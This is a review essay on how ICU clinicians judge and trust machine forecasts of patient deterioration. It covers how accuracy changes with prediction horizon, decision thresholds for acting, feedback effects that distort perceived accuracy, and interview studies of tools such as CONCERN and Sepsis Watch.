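# Clinicians' trust in intensive care predictions: the effects of accuracy and time horizon

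## What an intensive care forecast is and who decides whether to act on it

An intensive care unit (ICU) treats patients whose organs are failing or may soon fail. It provides closer nursing than an ordinary ward, continuous monitoring, and drugs and machines that support the heart, lungs or kidneys. An intensive care forecast is a computer's estimate of how likely an event is for one of these patients within a stated time, such as a drop in blood pressure in the next 15 minutes or a return to the ICU within a week of leaving it. The software bases the estimate on monitor readings and the patient's record. A nurse or doctor then decides whether to act on the estimate.

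Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) describe a typical case in *A Proactive Longitudinal Clinical Agent for ICU Monitoring*. The patient had been taken off noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Mean arterial pressure (the average over a heartbeat) then fell to 64 mmHg, rose to 67, and fell again to 60. ICUGuardian, a monitoring system that runs on a large language model, used these readings and the earlier use of the drug to warn that the patient would need it again. The hospital's staff restarted it 78.6 minutes later. They never saw the warning, because the researchers were replaying old records hour by hour.

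A nurse who saw such a warning could ignore it, check the patient, get the drug ready and call the doctor, or treat at once if the rules allow. Any of these can be a mistake. *Hypotension in ICU Patients Receiving Vasopressor Therapy* explains that low pressure deprives the brain and other tissues of blood, while too much of the drug strains the heart, can disturb its rhythm and can narrow the vessels so much that tissues again get too little blood. Guidelines for sepsis, the body's damaging reaction to an infection, recommend keeping the pressure at 65 or above. But Koebe, Saibel and colleagues (2025), in *Towards actionable hypotension prediction*, found that staff often start such drugs while the pressure is still over 65, presumably because they also consider the trend and the patient's history.

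Clinicians often have time to consider a warning before acting on it. Three ICU physicians reviewed 46 of ICUGuardian's warnings, and the median lead time (the gap between the warning and the start of treatment) was 4.84 hours.

### The data and the range of forecasts

The ICU at one Amsterdam UMC site has 50 beds and had 9,716 admissions in two years. The data system described in *From intensive care monitors to cloud environments* stores those patients' heart tracings, arterial pressure, airway flow and other signals in slices of 5.12 seconds. Forecasting models often use much less data. Koebe and colleagues used the charted blood pressures in MIMIC-III, a public database of American intensive care records, where a typical two-hour period had two or three readings.

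For decades, monitors have sounded an alarm when a reading crosses a preset limit, and staff can look at the screen to see whether the reading is real. A forecast is about something that has not happened yet, so when a patient looks well, the warning may be false, or correct but early. This makes verification, which means checking a forecast against the patient, the monitor or the record, much harder than checking an alarm.

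A forecast's prediction horizon is how far ahead it looks, and this varies widely. Some blood pressure forecasts cover only minutes, such as the Hypotension Prediction Index, which looks 5 to 15 minutes ahead. Its developers trained it on patients in the operating theatre, not in intensive care. Koebe and colleagues report a suspicion that the index's good results come largely from the current pressure, since a patient at 66 has a fair chance of soon being at 64.

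Forecasts of organ failure usually cover hours. The models in *Training and Scaling Compute-Optimal Physiological Waveform Foundation Models* (2026) estimate whether a patient will start a blood-pressure drug or go onto a ventilator within six hours, and whether a patient already on a ventilator will come off it within 24. Gim, Lim and colleagues (2026) use a 12-hour horizon in *Real-Time Machine Learning Model to Predict Cardiac Arrest Within 12 Hours*. Other forecasts cover days. Pacmed Critical, a Dutch product, estimates the risk that a patient will return to the ICU or die unexpectedly within seven days of leaving, according to ICT&health's *Explainable AI helps doctors assess safe ICU discharge*.

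The longest-range forecasts are of death or disability months later. *Exploring Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care Nursing* mentions a model that uses a heart tracing to predict death within a year, though its patients were not necessarily in intensive care.

Who has to respond to a forecast depends largely on its time horizon. Whoever is at the bedside has to respond to a five-minute warning. A six-hour warning leaves time to find a doctor, and a seven-day forecast informs the discussion about discharge. A one-year forecast may be relevant only to a conversation with the patient and family about how far treatment should go.

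Many of these forecasts predict what staff will do. Koebe and colleagues chose the start of drug treatment as their event because a doctor's decision, unlike a pressure threshold, takes the patient's circumstances into account. The definition of sepsis can also depend partly on what staff do. The 2026 waveform paper counts a patient as having sepsis when an organ-failure score rises by at least two points and staff suspect an infection, as shown by orders for a culture and antibiotics. However, a model trained this way learns past practice, including treatment that came too late or that the patient did not need.

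### Four measures of accuracy

Koebe and colleagues also report real values for the usual measures of accuracy. Using data from 23,356 ICU stays, they had a model predict whether staff would start a blood-pressure drug in the next 15 minutes. The model used two hours of blood pressure readings and information about the patient and other treatments. For comparison, they built a simpler model that used only the last blood pressure reading. Such a model produces a probability, and someone has to choose how high it must be to trigger a warning. The researchers set this threshold to catch about 80% of the treatment starts.

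| Measure | Meaning | Full model | Last reading only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of coming events that the tool flags | about 80% | about 80% |
| Specificity | Share of event-free cases that it leaves unflagged | 61% | 37% |
| Positive predictive value | Share of warnings that the event follows | 0.43% | 0.26% |
| AUROC | Chance that it ranks a random case with the event above a random case without it (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | 0.822 | 0.686 |

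The model's AUROC of 0.822 means that it sorts cases much better than the last reading alone. But staff start these drugs in just 0.2% of 15-minute periods, and mostly for that reason, only about one warning in 230 came before a treatment start, roughly double the usual chance. A nurse deciding whether to walk over to the bed would care far more about the third row of the table than the fourth.

The third row makes the model look a little worse than it is, though, because a warning counted as false if staff started the drug 40 minutes after it. Yang and colleagues had a similar difficulty with ICUGuardian, where 195 of 271 treatment warnings had no matching treatment in the period that counted. For 128 warnings, no such treatment appeared anywhere in the patient's stay, yet 83 of those 128 coincided with a relevant abnormal reading. It is hard to tell from a database whether they were false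 alarms or sensible prompts to look at the patient.

### From warning to action

A small study in Bristol gives some idea of how clinicians would handle such a prompt. For *Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems*, Clark, Wragg and colleagues (2024) interviewed four nurses and three resident doctors from the ICU of a large teaching hospital, in two groups, for about 35 minutes. A retitled version, *Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Transparent and Trustworthy Decision Support Systems* (2026), is due to appear in *JMIR Human Factors*. No consultants (the most senior doctors) took part, and much of the discussion was about when a patient can leave the unit. The participants also described their own habits, which is weaker evidence than observing them at work.

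Someone first has to notice the warning. ICU nurses often look after several patients at once, and *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* describes how alarms from different patients can sound together, so that the nurse must rank them. When Yang and colleagues applied simple threshold rules to their replayed records, the rules produced 45.3 alerts for every multi-organ deterioration they detected. One Bristol nurse welcomed alerts as a prompt to think about something that staff can forget during a busy admission, and the clinicians there were not opposed to alerts in general.

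Next, someone checks the patient. One Bristol doctor insisted on looking at the patient from the end of the bed, and gave the example of a delirious patient, who may need constant physical and verbal attention to stay safe, though little of that shows up in the numbers. Yang and colleagues concede that their replay could not capture bedside findings that nobody had recorded. The nurse who walks over therefore has information that the software lacks, which is a good reason to involve a person in the decision.

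The clinician then compares the forecast with their own view of the patient, which includes the trend and what is normal for that person. As a Bristol nurse pointed out, a blood pressure of 120/80 is quite abnormal for some groups of patients. One doctor would take an alert as a sign that they might have missed something, but would not act on the alert alone. Another said the team would note a suggestion that did not match the patient's state and "respectfully ignore it", as they already do all the time. There was also a worry that a doctor who sees three suggested options may never think of a fourth. If that is right, the comparison works best when clinicians form their own view before they see the computer's output.

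Consulting colleagues catches some errors. A Bristol doctor described making a decision and then having someone point out a drug or an abnormal blood test. Consulting also takes time, especially when shifts change, because an arriving doctor wants to get to know the patient before deciding anything. With a 12-hour forecast, the person who received the warning may well have gone home before the event.

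*From microscopy to antimicrobial decisions*, a review about infections in intensive care, suggests deciding whether to act by asking whether the signal is credible, whether it could change treatment and whether it comes early enough to matter. It also recommends confirmation before any high-stakes step. The second question is close to what researchers mean by actionability, which is whether a forecast points to something useful that staff can do now. Preparing often seems sensible by these tests, since little is lost by having a drug ready if the forecast turns out wrong. Some obstacles to acting have nothing to do with the forecast. For example, the Bristol nurses and doctors regularly keep patients who are fit to leave, because no suitable ward has a bed.

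Finally, the staff see what happened, but this can mislead them about whether the forecast was correct. If a nurse heeds a correct warning and the doctor treats early enough that the pressure never falls, the warning looks like a false alarm. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem for hospitals that track a tool's accuracy after they have begun to act on its predictions. The problem must similarly affect how a nurse remembers the tool's performance.

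### What nurses and doctors each control

Nurses' authority to act without a doctor varies by country, unit and treatment. The nurses in *Exploring Nurses' Experiences of Autonomy in Intensive Care Units* start chest compressions, adjust oxygen, and raise or lower noradrenaline on their own judgement and under hospital protocols. Regional nursing councils in Brazil are stricter, according to *Nurse autonomy in the management of vasoactive drugs*. The Bahia council allows only doctors to prescribe these drugs, change the dose or stop them, and the Paraná council finds no legal basis for nurses to alter the infusion, although several recent studies treat dose adjustment as ordinary nursing work. The same warning could therefore lead a nurse to increase a dose in one hospital and call a doctor in another. Restarting a drug, as in Yang and colleagues' case, would usually need a doctor in either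 hospital.

Doctors and nurses divide decisions about ventilators in a similar way. According to *Clinical practice, decision-making, and use of clinical decision support systems*, senior doctors mostly choose the first settings and lead the decision to remove the breathing tube, while nurses lead or share in adjusting the settings and deciding whether a patient is ready for less support. Nurses have the most freedom where each cares for a single patient. In a Norwegian study, nursing directors rated nurses' influence higher than physicians did.

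Researchers have most closely studied who decides when the decision is about discharge. *When, where, who, what, and why?* (de Hond, Vosslamber and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a hospital study a decision before it installs a tool for it. Observers first record the physical workflow (the time, place, people and materials) and then the cognitive workflow (the factors that influence the decision). The researchers tried this "five Ws" method on discharge from a Dutch ICU and found that it showed when and where the unit could use a forecast, and who could use it.

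For *The anatomy of clinical decision-making*, Becker and Hoyer (2024) spent 27 months observing an ICU that was introducing a decision-support tool designed without such groundwork. Many people contributed to each discharge decision, over a long period and in different places, but the tool's designers had assumed that one specialist makes it at a single moment. These findings probably apply better to forecasts made days ahead than minutes ahead, because staff must respond to falling blood pressure too quickly for such a long process.

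### Trust, reliance and the human in the loop

Trusting a forecast is different from acting on it. The standard account of this difference is *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that draws mostly on industry and transport rather than medicine. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that something will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour that can follow from trust. A person's beliefs about a tool shape their trust in it, trust shapes their intention to rely on it, and they act on that intention if circumstances permit.

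Clinicians' trust in a forecast often doesn't match their reliance on it. A nurse may trust a warning but not respond because another patient has stopped breathing, or may doubt the tool but respond anyway because checking the patient takes little time. Researchers can measure trust with a questionnaire, but they have to observe reliance. In *Intensive Care Unit Physicians’ Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Based Clinical Decision Support Tools*, 59 of 64 physicians at two Dutch ICUs agreed that a discharge forecast could be of value. They had not yet used the tool, so the survey measured their expectations of it rather than their reliance on it.

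Clinicians can also trust a forecast too much. Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* trusted its navigation system too much. They failed to intervene when it malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills had too little trust and rejected controllers that could have helped them. In an ICU, the corresponding errors are following a wrong forecast (overreliance) and rejecting a right one (underreliance).

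Lee and See add that a person may trust a machine as a whole, or trust some of its functions and not others. This matters for forecasts because one system may be good at predicting the next 15 minutes and poor at predicting the next 12 hours. A clinician who trusts both forecasts equally will trust the first too little or the second too much.

Nearly all the tools described here keep a "human in the loop", meaning that the clinician sees the forecast and makes the final decision. Poursoltan and colleagues distinguish this from three other arrangements: silent use, where the software runs but nobody sees its output; "human on the loop" use, where the software acts first and staff review it afterwards; and automation with set rules for passing difficult cases to a person. They also point out that clinicians who usually agree with a tool may be relying on it appropriately or too much, and a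 hospital cannot tell which from the agreement rate alone.

Regulators emphasize the clinician's role. The European Union's AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system have the authority and the technical means to adapt it or switch it off, according to the hospital guidance *The EU AI Act*. American law exempts some decision-support software from the rules for medical devices, and the Food and Drug Administration explains its reading of the exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis of a recommendation. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that the agency thinks clinicians may be unable to do this when a decision is time-critical. The agency has not defined "time-critical". A blood pressure warning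 given five minutes ahead would presumably count, but it is unclear whether one given six hours ahead would.

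## How accuracy changes with the time horizon and when acting early is worthwhile

Predictions made further ahead give staff more time to act but are usually less accurate, so an accuracy figure means little without its time horizon. A day's warning may be useful even if most such warnings are wrong, whereas a warning that is almost always right is useless if it comes seconds before the patient collapses.

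### The loss of accuracy at longer horizons

In *Machine learning-based early detection of abnormal heart rate in critically ill patients*, Ferreira and Elvas (2026) measured the loss of accuracy at longer time horizons, using records from a large Lisbon hospital. Their model used vital signs and basic patient details to predict whether a patient's heart rate would be far outside that patient's usual range at a set time in the future.

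| Horizon | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 0.84 | 93.2% | 71.4% |
| 30 minutes | 0.83 | 90.1% | 69.8% |
| 60 minutes | 0.79 | 86.7% | 67.2% |
| 75 minutes | 0.78 | 85.4% | 66.1% |
| 120 minutes | 0.74 | 79.8% | 62.3% |

The researchers chose a time horizon of 75 minutes, partly because that leaves time for a nurse or on-call doctor to look at the patient, recheck the vital signs and call a specialist team.

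The downward trend is plausible, but the positive predictive values look much too high. At 75 minutes, 71.8% of all the model's predictions were correct. Combined with the sensitivity and positive predictive value in the table, this implies that about 48% of the test cases were abnormal, but the paper reports 9 to 12%. If 10% were abnormal, only about one in five warnings from a model with the same sensitivity and specificity would be correct. In *The prophet's rite of passage*, an opinion article on real-time prediction, Keidar and Yaniv (2025) warn that many studies test a tool on equal numbers of periods with and without the event, although the event is rare in practice. Such testing would produce figures like these, but it is unclear whether it was used in Lisbon.

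Another reason for caution about the result at 15 minutes is that one of the model's inputs, pulse rate, is nearly the same measurement as heart rate, and an abnormal heart rate often stays abnormal for that long. Koebe and colleagues reported a similar suspicion about the Hypotension Prediction Index.

Accuracy also falls as the time horizon lengthens in data that come only from intensive care. *Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework* tested predictions of death in four databases, including predictions made earlier in the stay. In the American MIMIC data, the AUROC was 0.965 at the end of the stay, 0.938 six hours earlier and 0.789 three days earlier. Only patients with long stays can have a forecast three days before the end, so part of the drop may come from comparing different patients.

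Sepsis forecasts also become less accurate as the horizon lengthens. In *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues (2026) tested hourly forecasts on the American database they had used to train the model. The AUROC was 0.87 for sepsis within one hour and 0.84 for sepsis within six. When they applied the same model to eight ICUs in Berlin, the six-hour AUROC fell to 0.67, so changing hospitals reduced accuracy far more than extending the horizon by five hours.

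Accuracy also depends on the type of unit. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second version of a widely used sepsis model silently during 198,494 hospital visits in the north-eastern United States. For sepsis within eight hours, the AUROC was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in ICUs. They think the model did worst in ICUs because most patients there already have abnormal readings, which makes it harder to pick out those about to get worse. An ICU nurse who has read a good overall figure for such a tool may therefore expect too much of it.

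### How a short-horizon model can give an early warning

In *Deep learning models for acute kidney injury prediction*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) found evidence against buying a model trained to look three days ahead, even for a hospital that wants three days' notice. Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function. The researchers trained five kinds of model on admissions to a Korean hospital and tested them there, at a second Korean hospital and on American intensive care records.

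The researchers made three versions of each model. For patients who developed kidney injury, one version learned from the whole record up to the injury (a 0-hour horizon), and the other two learned from records that stopped 48 or 72 hours before it. To imitate continuous monitoring, the researchers then ran each model on all the data available so far, producing a new estimate every 12 hours from three days before the injury.

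In all 15 combinations of model and hospital, the 0-hour models got better at separating patients who would develop kidney injury from those who would not as onset approached. The 48-hour models improved reliably in nine of the 15 combinations, and the 72-hour models in seven. Among the American ICU patients, the AUROC of the researchers' preferred 0-hour model rose from 0.732 three days before onset to 0.981 at onset. The AUROC of one 72-hour model fell from 0.738 to 0.513 over the same period, which is little better than guessing.

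Lee and colleagues attribute this to what each model could learn from its training records. By their account, serious damage begins roughly 48 hours before doctors can diagnose it, so records that stop 72 hours before the diagnosis contain almost none of the low blood pressure, inflammation or other problems that lead up to the injury. A model trained on those records learns from faint signs, some of them coincidental, and has no examples linking the stronger, later signs to the injury. The 0-hour models had examples of the whole course, so they could recognize its beginning in a new patient.

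This is why the prediction horizon and the lead time can differ. The preferred model had a horizon of zero, but its first warning came a median of 73 to 93 hours before the injury, depending on the hospital. The lead time can also be shorter than the horizon. When Dutta and colleagues used a warning threshold that balanced sensitivity against false alarms, the median lead time was only 3.4 hours, though a quarter of the lead times were longer than 22 hours.

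The long lead times for kidney injury have limits. Lee and colleagues included patients with kidney injury only if they had been in hospital for at least 96 hours, which left out the many ICU patients whose kidneys fail soon after they arrive. Only 273 of the American patients had the injury. The preferred model's earliest warnings, three days ahead, were its least reliable, with an AUROC between 0.73 and 0.81. Nobody has yet tested whether the warnings would help patients. The lead author works for a company, AITRICS. The result probably also depends on the illness, since kidney injury develops over days, while a sudden event such as a blocked breathing tube has no long onset for a model to detect.

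The same study shows that a single accuracy figure can be a poor guide to how a model performs in daily use. The model with the best AUROC in the ordinary test (0.961) issued alerts for more than 98% of the patients without kidney injury when it ran continuously at a threshold of 0.5. The preferred model had a lower AUROC (0.924) but issued alerts for about 7% of these patients.

### Why more warnings can be right when the model is worse

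More patients will deteriorate in the next day than in the next hour. Because a longer window contains more events, the share of warnings that are correct can rise even as the model gets worse at distinguishing patients who will deteriorate from those who won't. The invented figures below illustrate this. Each column covers 1,000 patient-periods, each of which is one patient followed for the length of one forecast.

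| Per 1,000 patient-periods | Short horizon | Long horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Periods with the event | 50 (5%) | 150 (15%) |
| Sensitivity | 85% | 70% |
| Specificity | 90% | 80% |
| Events with a warning | 42.5 | 105 |
| Events without a warning | 7.5 | 45 |
| False alarms | 95 | 170 |
| All warnings | 137.5 | 275 |
| Positive predictive value | 31% | 38% |

The long-horizon tool has lower sensitivity and lower specificity, and yet a nurse who answers its warnings will find them right more often. The arithmetic is easiest to follow in odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not:

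odds after a warning = odds before it × sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity)

For the short horizon, this gives odds of 5/95 × 8.5, or 0.45, which is a probability of 31%. For the long horizon, it gives 15/85 × 3.5, or 0.62, which is 38%. The long-horizon warning is weaker evidence, since it multiplies the odds by 3.5 instead of 8.5, but it starts from a higher risk. With these sensitivities and specificities, a long-horizon warning is more likely to be correct than a short-horizon one only if more than about 11% of the long periods contain the event.

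Real forecasts of death show a milder version of this pattern. Ismukhamedova, Bakanova and colleagues (2026), in *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements*, used the first six hours of an ICU stay to predict death within 48 hours, seven days or 30 days. As the horizon lengthened, the share of patients who died rose from 3.5% to 6.9% to 10.6%, and the AUROC fell from 0.937 to 0.911 to 0.897. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the positive predictive value averaged over all levels of sensitivity, was 0.546 at 48 hours, 0.544 at seven days and 0.581 at 30 days. So the 30-day forecasts ranked patients least accurately but scored slightly higher than the others on this second measure, which depends on the share of warnings that are correct.

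In the Lisbon study, by contrast, positive predictive value fell as the horizon grew. Most ICU tools predict whether something will happen *within* a period, so a longer horizon allows more time for events to occur. This does not apply to the Lisbon study because Ferreira and Elvas predicted the heart rate *at* one moment, for example two hours later. A buyer comparing two tools has to find out which kind of horizon each one uses.

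Do and colleagues therefore advise against comparing raw positive predictive values across horizons of the second kind, and instead divide each value by the event rate. In the invented example, a patient's risk is 6.2 times the usual level after a short-horizon warning and 2.5 times after a long-horizon warning. This ratio better measures what the software contributes, but the bedside nurse still needs the raw positive predictive value.

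### How likely an event must be before acting makes sense

Whether 31% is high enough depends on what acting costs and what it achieves. Let *p* be the probability of the event. Let *H* be the harm of acting when the event was not coming, and *B* the benefit of acting in time when it was. On average, acting gains *B* with probability *p* and costs *H* with probability 1 − *p*. It is therefore worthwhile when

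*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *H*

and rearranging gives

*p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*)

Only the ratio of harm to benefit matters, so any unit will do. The values in this table are again invented.

| Possible action | *H* | *B* | Act if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment after a warning in good time | 1 | 4 | 20% |
| The same treatment after a warning too late to help much | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| A cheap bedside check | 0.1 | 1 | 9% |

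Suppose the short-horizon tool in the earlier example warns so late that treatment has little effect, while the long-horizon tool leaves enough time for treatment to work. The short-horizon tool's warnings are right 31% of the time, which is below the 50% needed to justify late treatment. The long-horizon tool's warnings are right 38% of the time, well above the 20% needed to justify early treatment. Treatment is then worthwhile only after a warning from the long-horizon tool, even though that tool is worse at telling patients apart. A check that takes little effort would make sense after a warning from either tool.

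Decision curve analysis uses the same rule to judge whether a prediction model is worth having. It counts the correct warnings and subtracts the false ones, with each false warning weighted by *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chosen threshold. *Development and validation of prediction models for diabetic retinopathy*, a study from outside intensive care, gives the example of a 10% threshold, at which a false warning counts for one-ninth of a correct one. Dutta and colleagues applied the method to the sepsis model and found the model useful only at low thresholds. At the balanced setting, 11.4% of the flagged visits involved sepsis, which by the invented values above would justify looking at the patient but not treating for sepsis straight away. Most of those visits were to emergency departments, and the figure for an ICU could be quite different.

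Checks on patients take little staff time only if there are few of them. In Berlin, Do and colleagues set their model to catch 80% of sepsis, and it would have sounded 0.55 alarms an hour for each patient without sepsis. Silencing the alarm for four hours after each warning reduced this to 0.14. A nurse with two such patients would still get three or four false alarms in a 12-hour shift, on top of those from the monitors, and each one would take attention from another patient. Keidar and Yaniv point out that the timing of false alarms matters as well as their number. In their example of a device that calls an ambulance, 30 false alarms within an hour cause one wasted journey, while 30 spread over four months cause a wasted journey every few days.

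The benefit *B* depends on how much time is left. Keidar and Yaniv describe an alarm that correctly predicts a cardiac arrest outside hospital, but only 20 seconds ahead, which is too late to help an ambulance crew. They propose that researchers first decide what people should do after an alarm, and count an event as caught only if the alarm left time to do it. Some studies of intensive care tools already report something similar. *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* (Starke, Gille and colleagues, 2025) cites a system that predicted 90% of cases of circulatory failure, 82% of them more than two hours ahead.

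At long horizons, staff can also wait and reassess the patient. They are then choosing between acting now and acting later with better information, so *B* is only the part of the benefit that waiting would lose. If treating now would bring a benefit of 4 and treating in three hours would still bring 3.5, *B* is 0.5, and with *H* at 1 the threshold for treating now rises to 67%. This may be one reason clinicians disagree about how early a warning should come. It also suggests that the sensible response to many 12-hour forecasts is to repeat a blood test or watch the patient more closely.

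People may also weigh harm and benefit differently. *Evaluating clinical utility of multi-category outcome risk prediction models* notes that patients and clinicians can have different thresholds. Two doctors could believe the same 31% forecast equally and still make opposite decisions because one worries more about the side effects of treatment. A researcher might mistake that doctor's decision not to treat for distrust of the forecast.

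All of this assumes that *p* is the patient's real risk, but the number on the screen may not be. In the sepsis model that Dutta and colleagues tested, a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk. Even when a tool displays a probability, it may be badly calibrated, meaning that its probabilities do not match how often events happen. Ismukhamedova and colleagues developed a model of 30-day death on patients in Boston, then tested it at another American hospital. Among the tenth of patients with the highest predicted risk, the predictions averaged 17 percentage points too high, although the average error over all patients was under two points. A doctor at that hospital who used a threshold of 50% could be acting on patients whose real risk was closer to a third.

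### Why staff struggle to learn how accurate a tool is

Staff could learn to correct such errors through experience if they could see how often a tool was right, but a correct warning looks like a false alarm when treatment prevents the event. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* points out that the model then appears to overestimate the danger.

Effective treatment can make a warning tool look much less accurate, and the more events the treatment prevents, the larger the apparent drop. In the invented example, the short-horizon tool gave 137.5 warnings, of which 42.5 were right. If staff treat every patient with a warning and prevent half of the coming events, only about 21 events will follow those warnings. The positive predictive value then appears to fall from 31% to 15%, and the sensitivity from 85% to 74%, although the software has not changed.

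In *The early warning paradox*, Logan Ellis, Palmer and colleagues (2025) looked for traces of this effect in records from King's College Hospital in London by comparing haemoglobin and age as predictors of death within 24 hours. Low haemoglobin can be a sign of bleeding, which doctors can often treat, but it predicted death no better than chance. Age, which doctors cannot treat, predicted it far better. Logan Ellis and colleagues argue that treatment had broken the link between low haemoglobin and death. The experiment cannot prove this, since many patients with low haemoglobin have a long-standing condition and are in no immediate danger. But it shows that a hospital that chose its warnings by their accuracy on old records could send staff to the oldest patient instead of the one who is bleeding.

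It would be just as wrong to count every false alarm as a patient saved by early treatment. When a patient stays well after a warning and a treatment, a nurse cannot tell whether the treatment worked or the patient was never in danger. Logan Ellis and colleagues cite two randomised trials of pop-up alerts for kidney injury. The alerts changed what clinicians did, but patients fared no better overall. In one trial, the death rate at non-teaching hospitals was 15.6% with alerts and 8.6% without.

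Forecasts of death can instead look more accurate than they are. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of doctors who withdraw life support because a model predicts that the patient will die. The patient then dies, and the forecast looks correct even if the patient could have lived. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can therefore stay accurate after a hospital adopts it and still do harm, and that a loss of accuracy may be a sign that it is helping. Nurses and doctors who judge tools by their record may underestimate the reliability of warnings of treatable low blood pressure and overestimate that of forecasts of death.

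Distant outcomes are also hard to learn from because the clinician who received the warning is usually no longer caring for the patient when they occur. In the Berlin data, about half of ICU stays lasted a day or less. Among the Boston patients who died in hospital, the median time from ICU admission to death was 4.4 days, and a quarter died after more than ten days. A nurse will probably still be in the room when a 15-minute forecast can be checked, but will often have handed the patient over to a ward before anyone could know whether a seven-day forecast was right.

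Even with complete feedback, an individual clinician would learn slowly how accurate each tool is. After 20 warnings from each tool in the invented example, a nurse would expect about six correct ones at the short horizon and seven or eight at the long horizon, but about a quarter of the time the short-horizon tool would have more correct warnings by chance. A hospital that links every warning to what happened later can count far more cases, but treatment distorts its figures just as it distorts the nurse's impression. Logan Ellis and colleagues therefore want randomised trials before hospitals adopt such tools widely, since a trial can compare similar patients with and without the warnings.

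## The view that trust follows accuracy

The simplest account of trust in forecasts is that it follows accuracy. Staff begin unsure of a tool, see how often it is right, and trust it accordingly. Clinicians often describe their own trust this way. *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Schwartz, George and colleagues, 2022) quotes a physician as saying, "The more accurate it is, the more trust I have in the tool." *Trust criteria for artificial intelligence in health* (Kostick-Quenet, Lang and colleagues, 2023) quotes a heart specialist who cared little how a survival estimate was derived: "if it works well then it works well". In *Needs and barriers of healthcare teams to implement real-time AI* (Barry, Purdue and colleagues, 2026), a nursing coordinator in a cardiothoracic ICU, which treats patients after heart and chest surgery, said they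 would first have to see a tool "be right a couple of times".

The view is plausible because staff trust a tool when they expect it to help, and a forecast unrelated to what happens cannot help. Clinicians would not need to understand the model. Some of the heart specialists said a "black box" did not much bother them if studies had tested it on suitable patients. The view's main appeal is that trust would be calibrated, so a hospital would only have to buy a good tool and let staff watch it work.

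Poor accuracy would also explain why staff ignore some existing tools. The cardiothoracic ICU had a sepsis forecast in its records system, but staff rarely used it and thought it inaccurate. *Perceptions on artificial intelligence among anaesthesia and intensive care professionals* (Theilen, Kramer and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 510 people in 2023. Of these, 59.8% were sceptical of AI decision support because they feared inaccurate results, and 64.9% because they thought too few studies had validated it.

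### How clinicians judged a deterioration forecast

Schwartz and colleagues interviewed eight nurses, eight physicians and a physician assistant at two American hospitals. All had worked for one to six months with CONCERN, software that forecasts whether a hospital patient will deteriorate. Nurses chart differently when a patient worries them, and CONCERN relies on this. It uses the content and frequency of their notes, how often they take and comment on vital signs, and the drugs they give. It shows a green, yellow or red circle beside the patient's name.

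Schwartz and colleagues used Madsen and Gregor's framework of human-computer trust, which defines trust as being confident in a decision aid's output and willing to act on it. The framework separates trust based on reasoning from trust based on feeling. The researchers studied two sources of trust based on reasoning. "Perceived understandability" means that users can form a picture of how the system behaves and predict what it will do. "Perceived technical competence" means that users think the system performs accurately with the information it receives.

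Both mattered to the clinicians, but they judged technical competence mainly by comparing the colour with their own impression of the patient. One nurse said that a green circle beside a worrying patient could reduce their trust. Nobody asked for an accuracy figure until the interviewer raised it. These clinicians therefore used "accuracy" largely to mean agreement with their own view at the time, rather than with what later happened to patients. A tool that agreed with staff about every patient would seem perfectly accurate by that standard but give them no new information.

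Some of the agreement between the CONCERN score and nurses' impressions probably arises because worried nurses chart more, which can raise the score. Some nurses had even changed their charting, or said they would, to make the score match their impression. Anyone who trusted the tool because it agreed with the nurse would therefore be counting the nurse's opinion twice.

The clinicians also considered whether the data made sense. One nurse doubted that the frequency of notes could reveal much, because nurses write one at the end of every shift regardless of what happened. A physician expected to rely on such a tool more at night, when covering patients they knew less well. A wrong forecast did little to reduce some clinicians' trust, because they treated it as one piece of information among many. One physician recalled a yellow circle caused by heavy charting for unrelated reasons, but was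 still glad it prompted them to look.

Clinicians described three further influences on trust in the interviews. They wanted evidence that the tool had helped patients, either from published studies or from colleagues' stories. Some wanted the tool to come with a rule for action, such as "above this score, do this", while others were content with a reason to open the patient's chart. One physician also wanted studies of whether the model was fair to all groups of patients.

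These findings may not carry over to intensive care. CONCERN ran in some ICUs, but the researchers could not recruit anyone who worked in one. The participants also knew that the interviewer belonged to the CONCERN team, which may have softened their criticism.

### Why nurses and doctors disagreed about Sepsis Watch

People at Duke University Hospital who used the same prediction tool for the same patients formed different opinions of it, whereas their opinions should have been similar if trust simply followed accuracy. The tool, Sepsis Watch, estimates every hour whether each emergency patient will develop sepsis in the next four hours. A nurse from the rapid response team monitors the estimates from elsewhere in the hospital and phones the emergency physician about patients at high risk. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, Lin and colleagues, 2020)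 reports interviews with eight of these nurses and seven of the physicians, starting four months after the hospital introduced the system.

The nurses said their trust grew as the predictions came true. The physicians trusted the model less and mentioned both missed cases and false alarms. One had sent at least two patients to intensive care without getting a call about them. Another complained that whenever they ordered blood cultures, a call followed an hour later.

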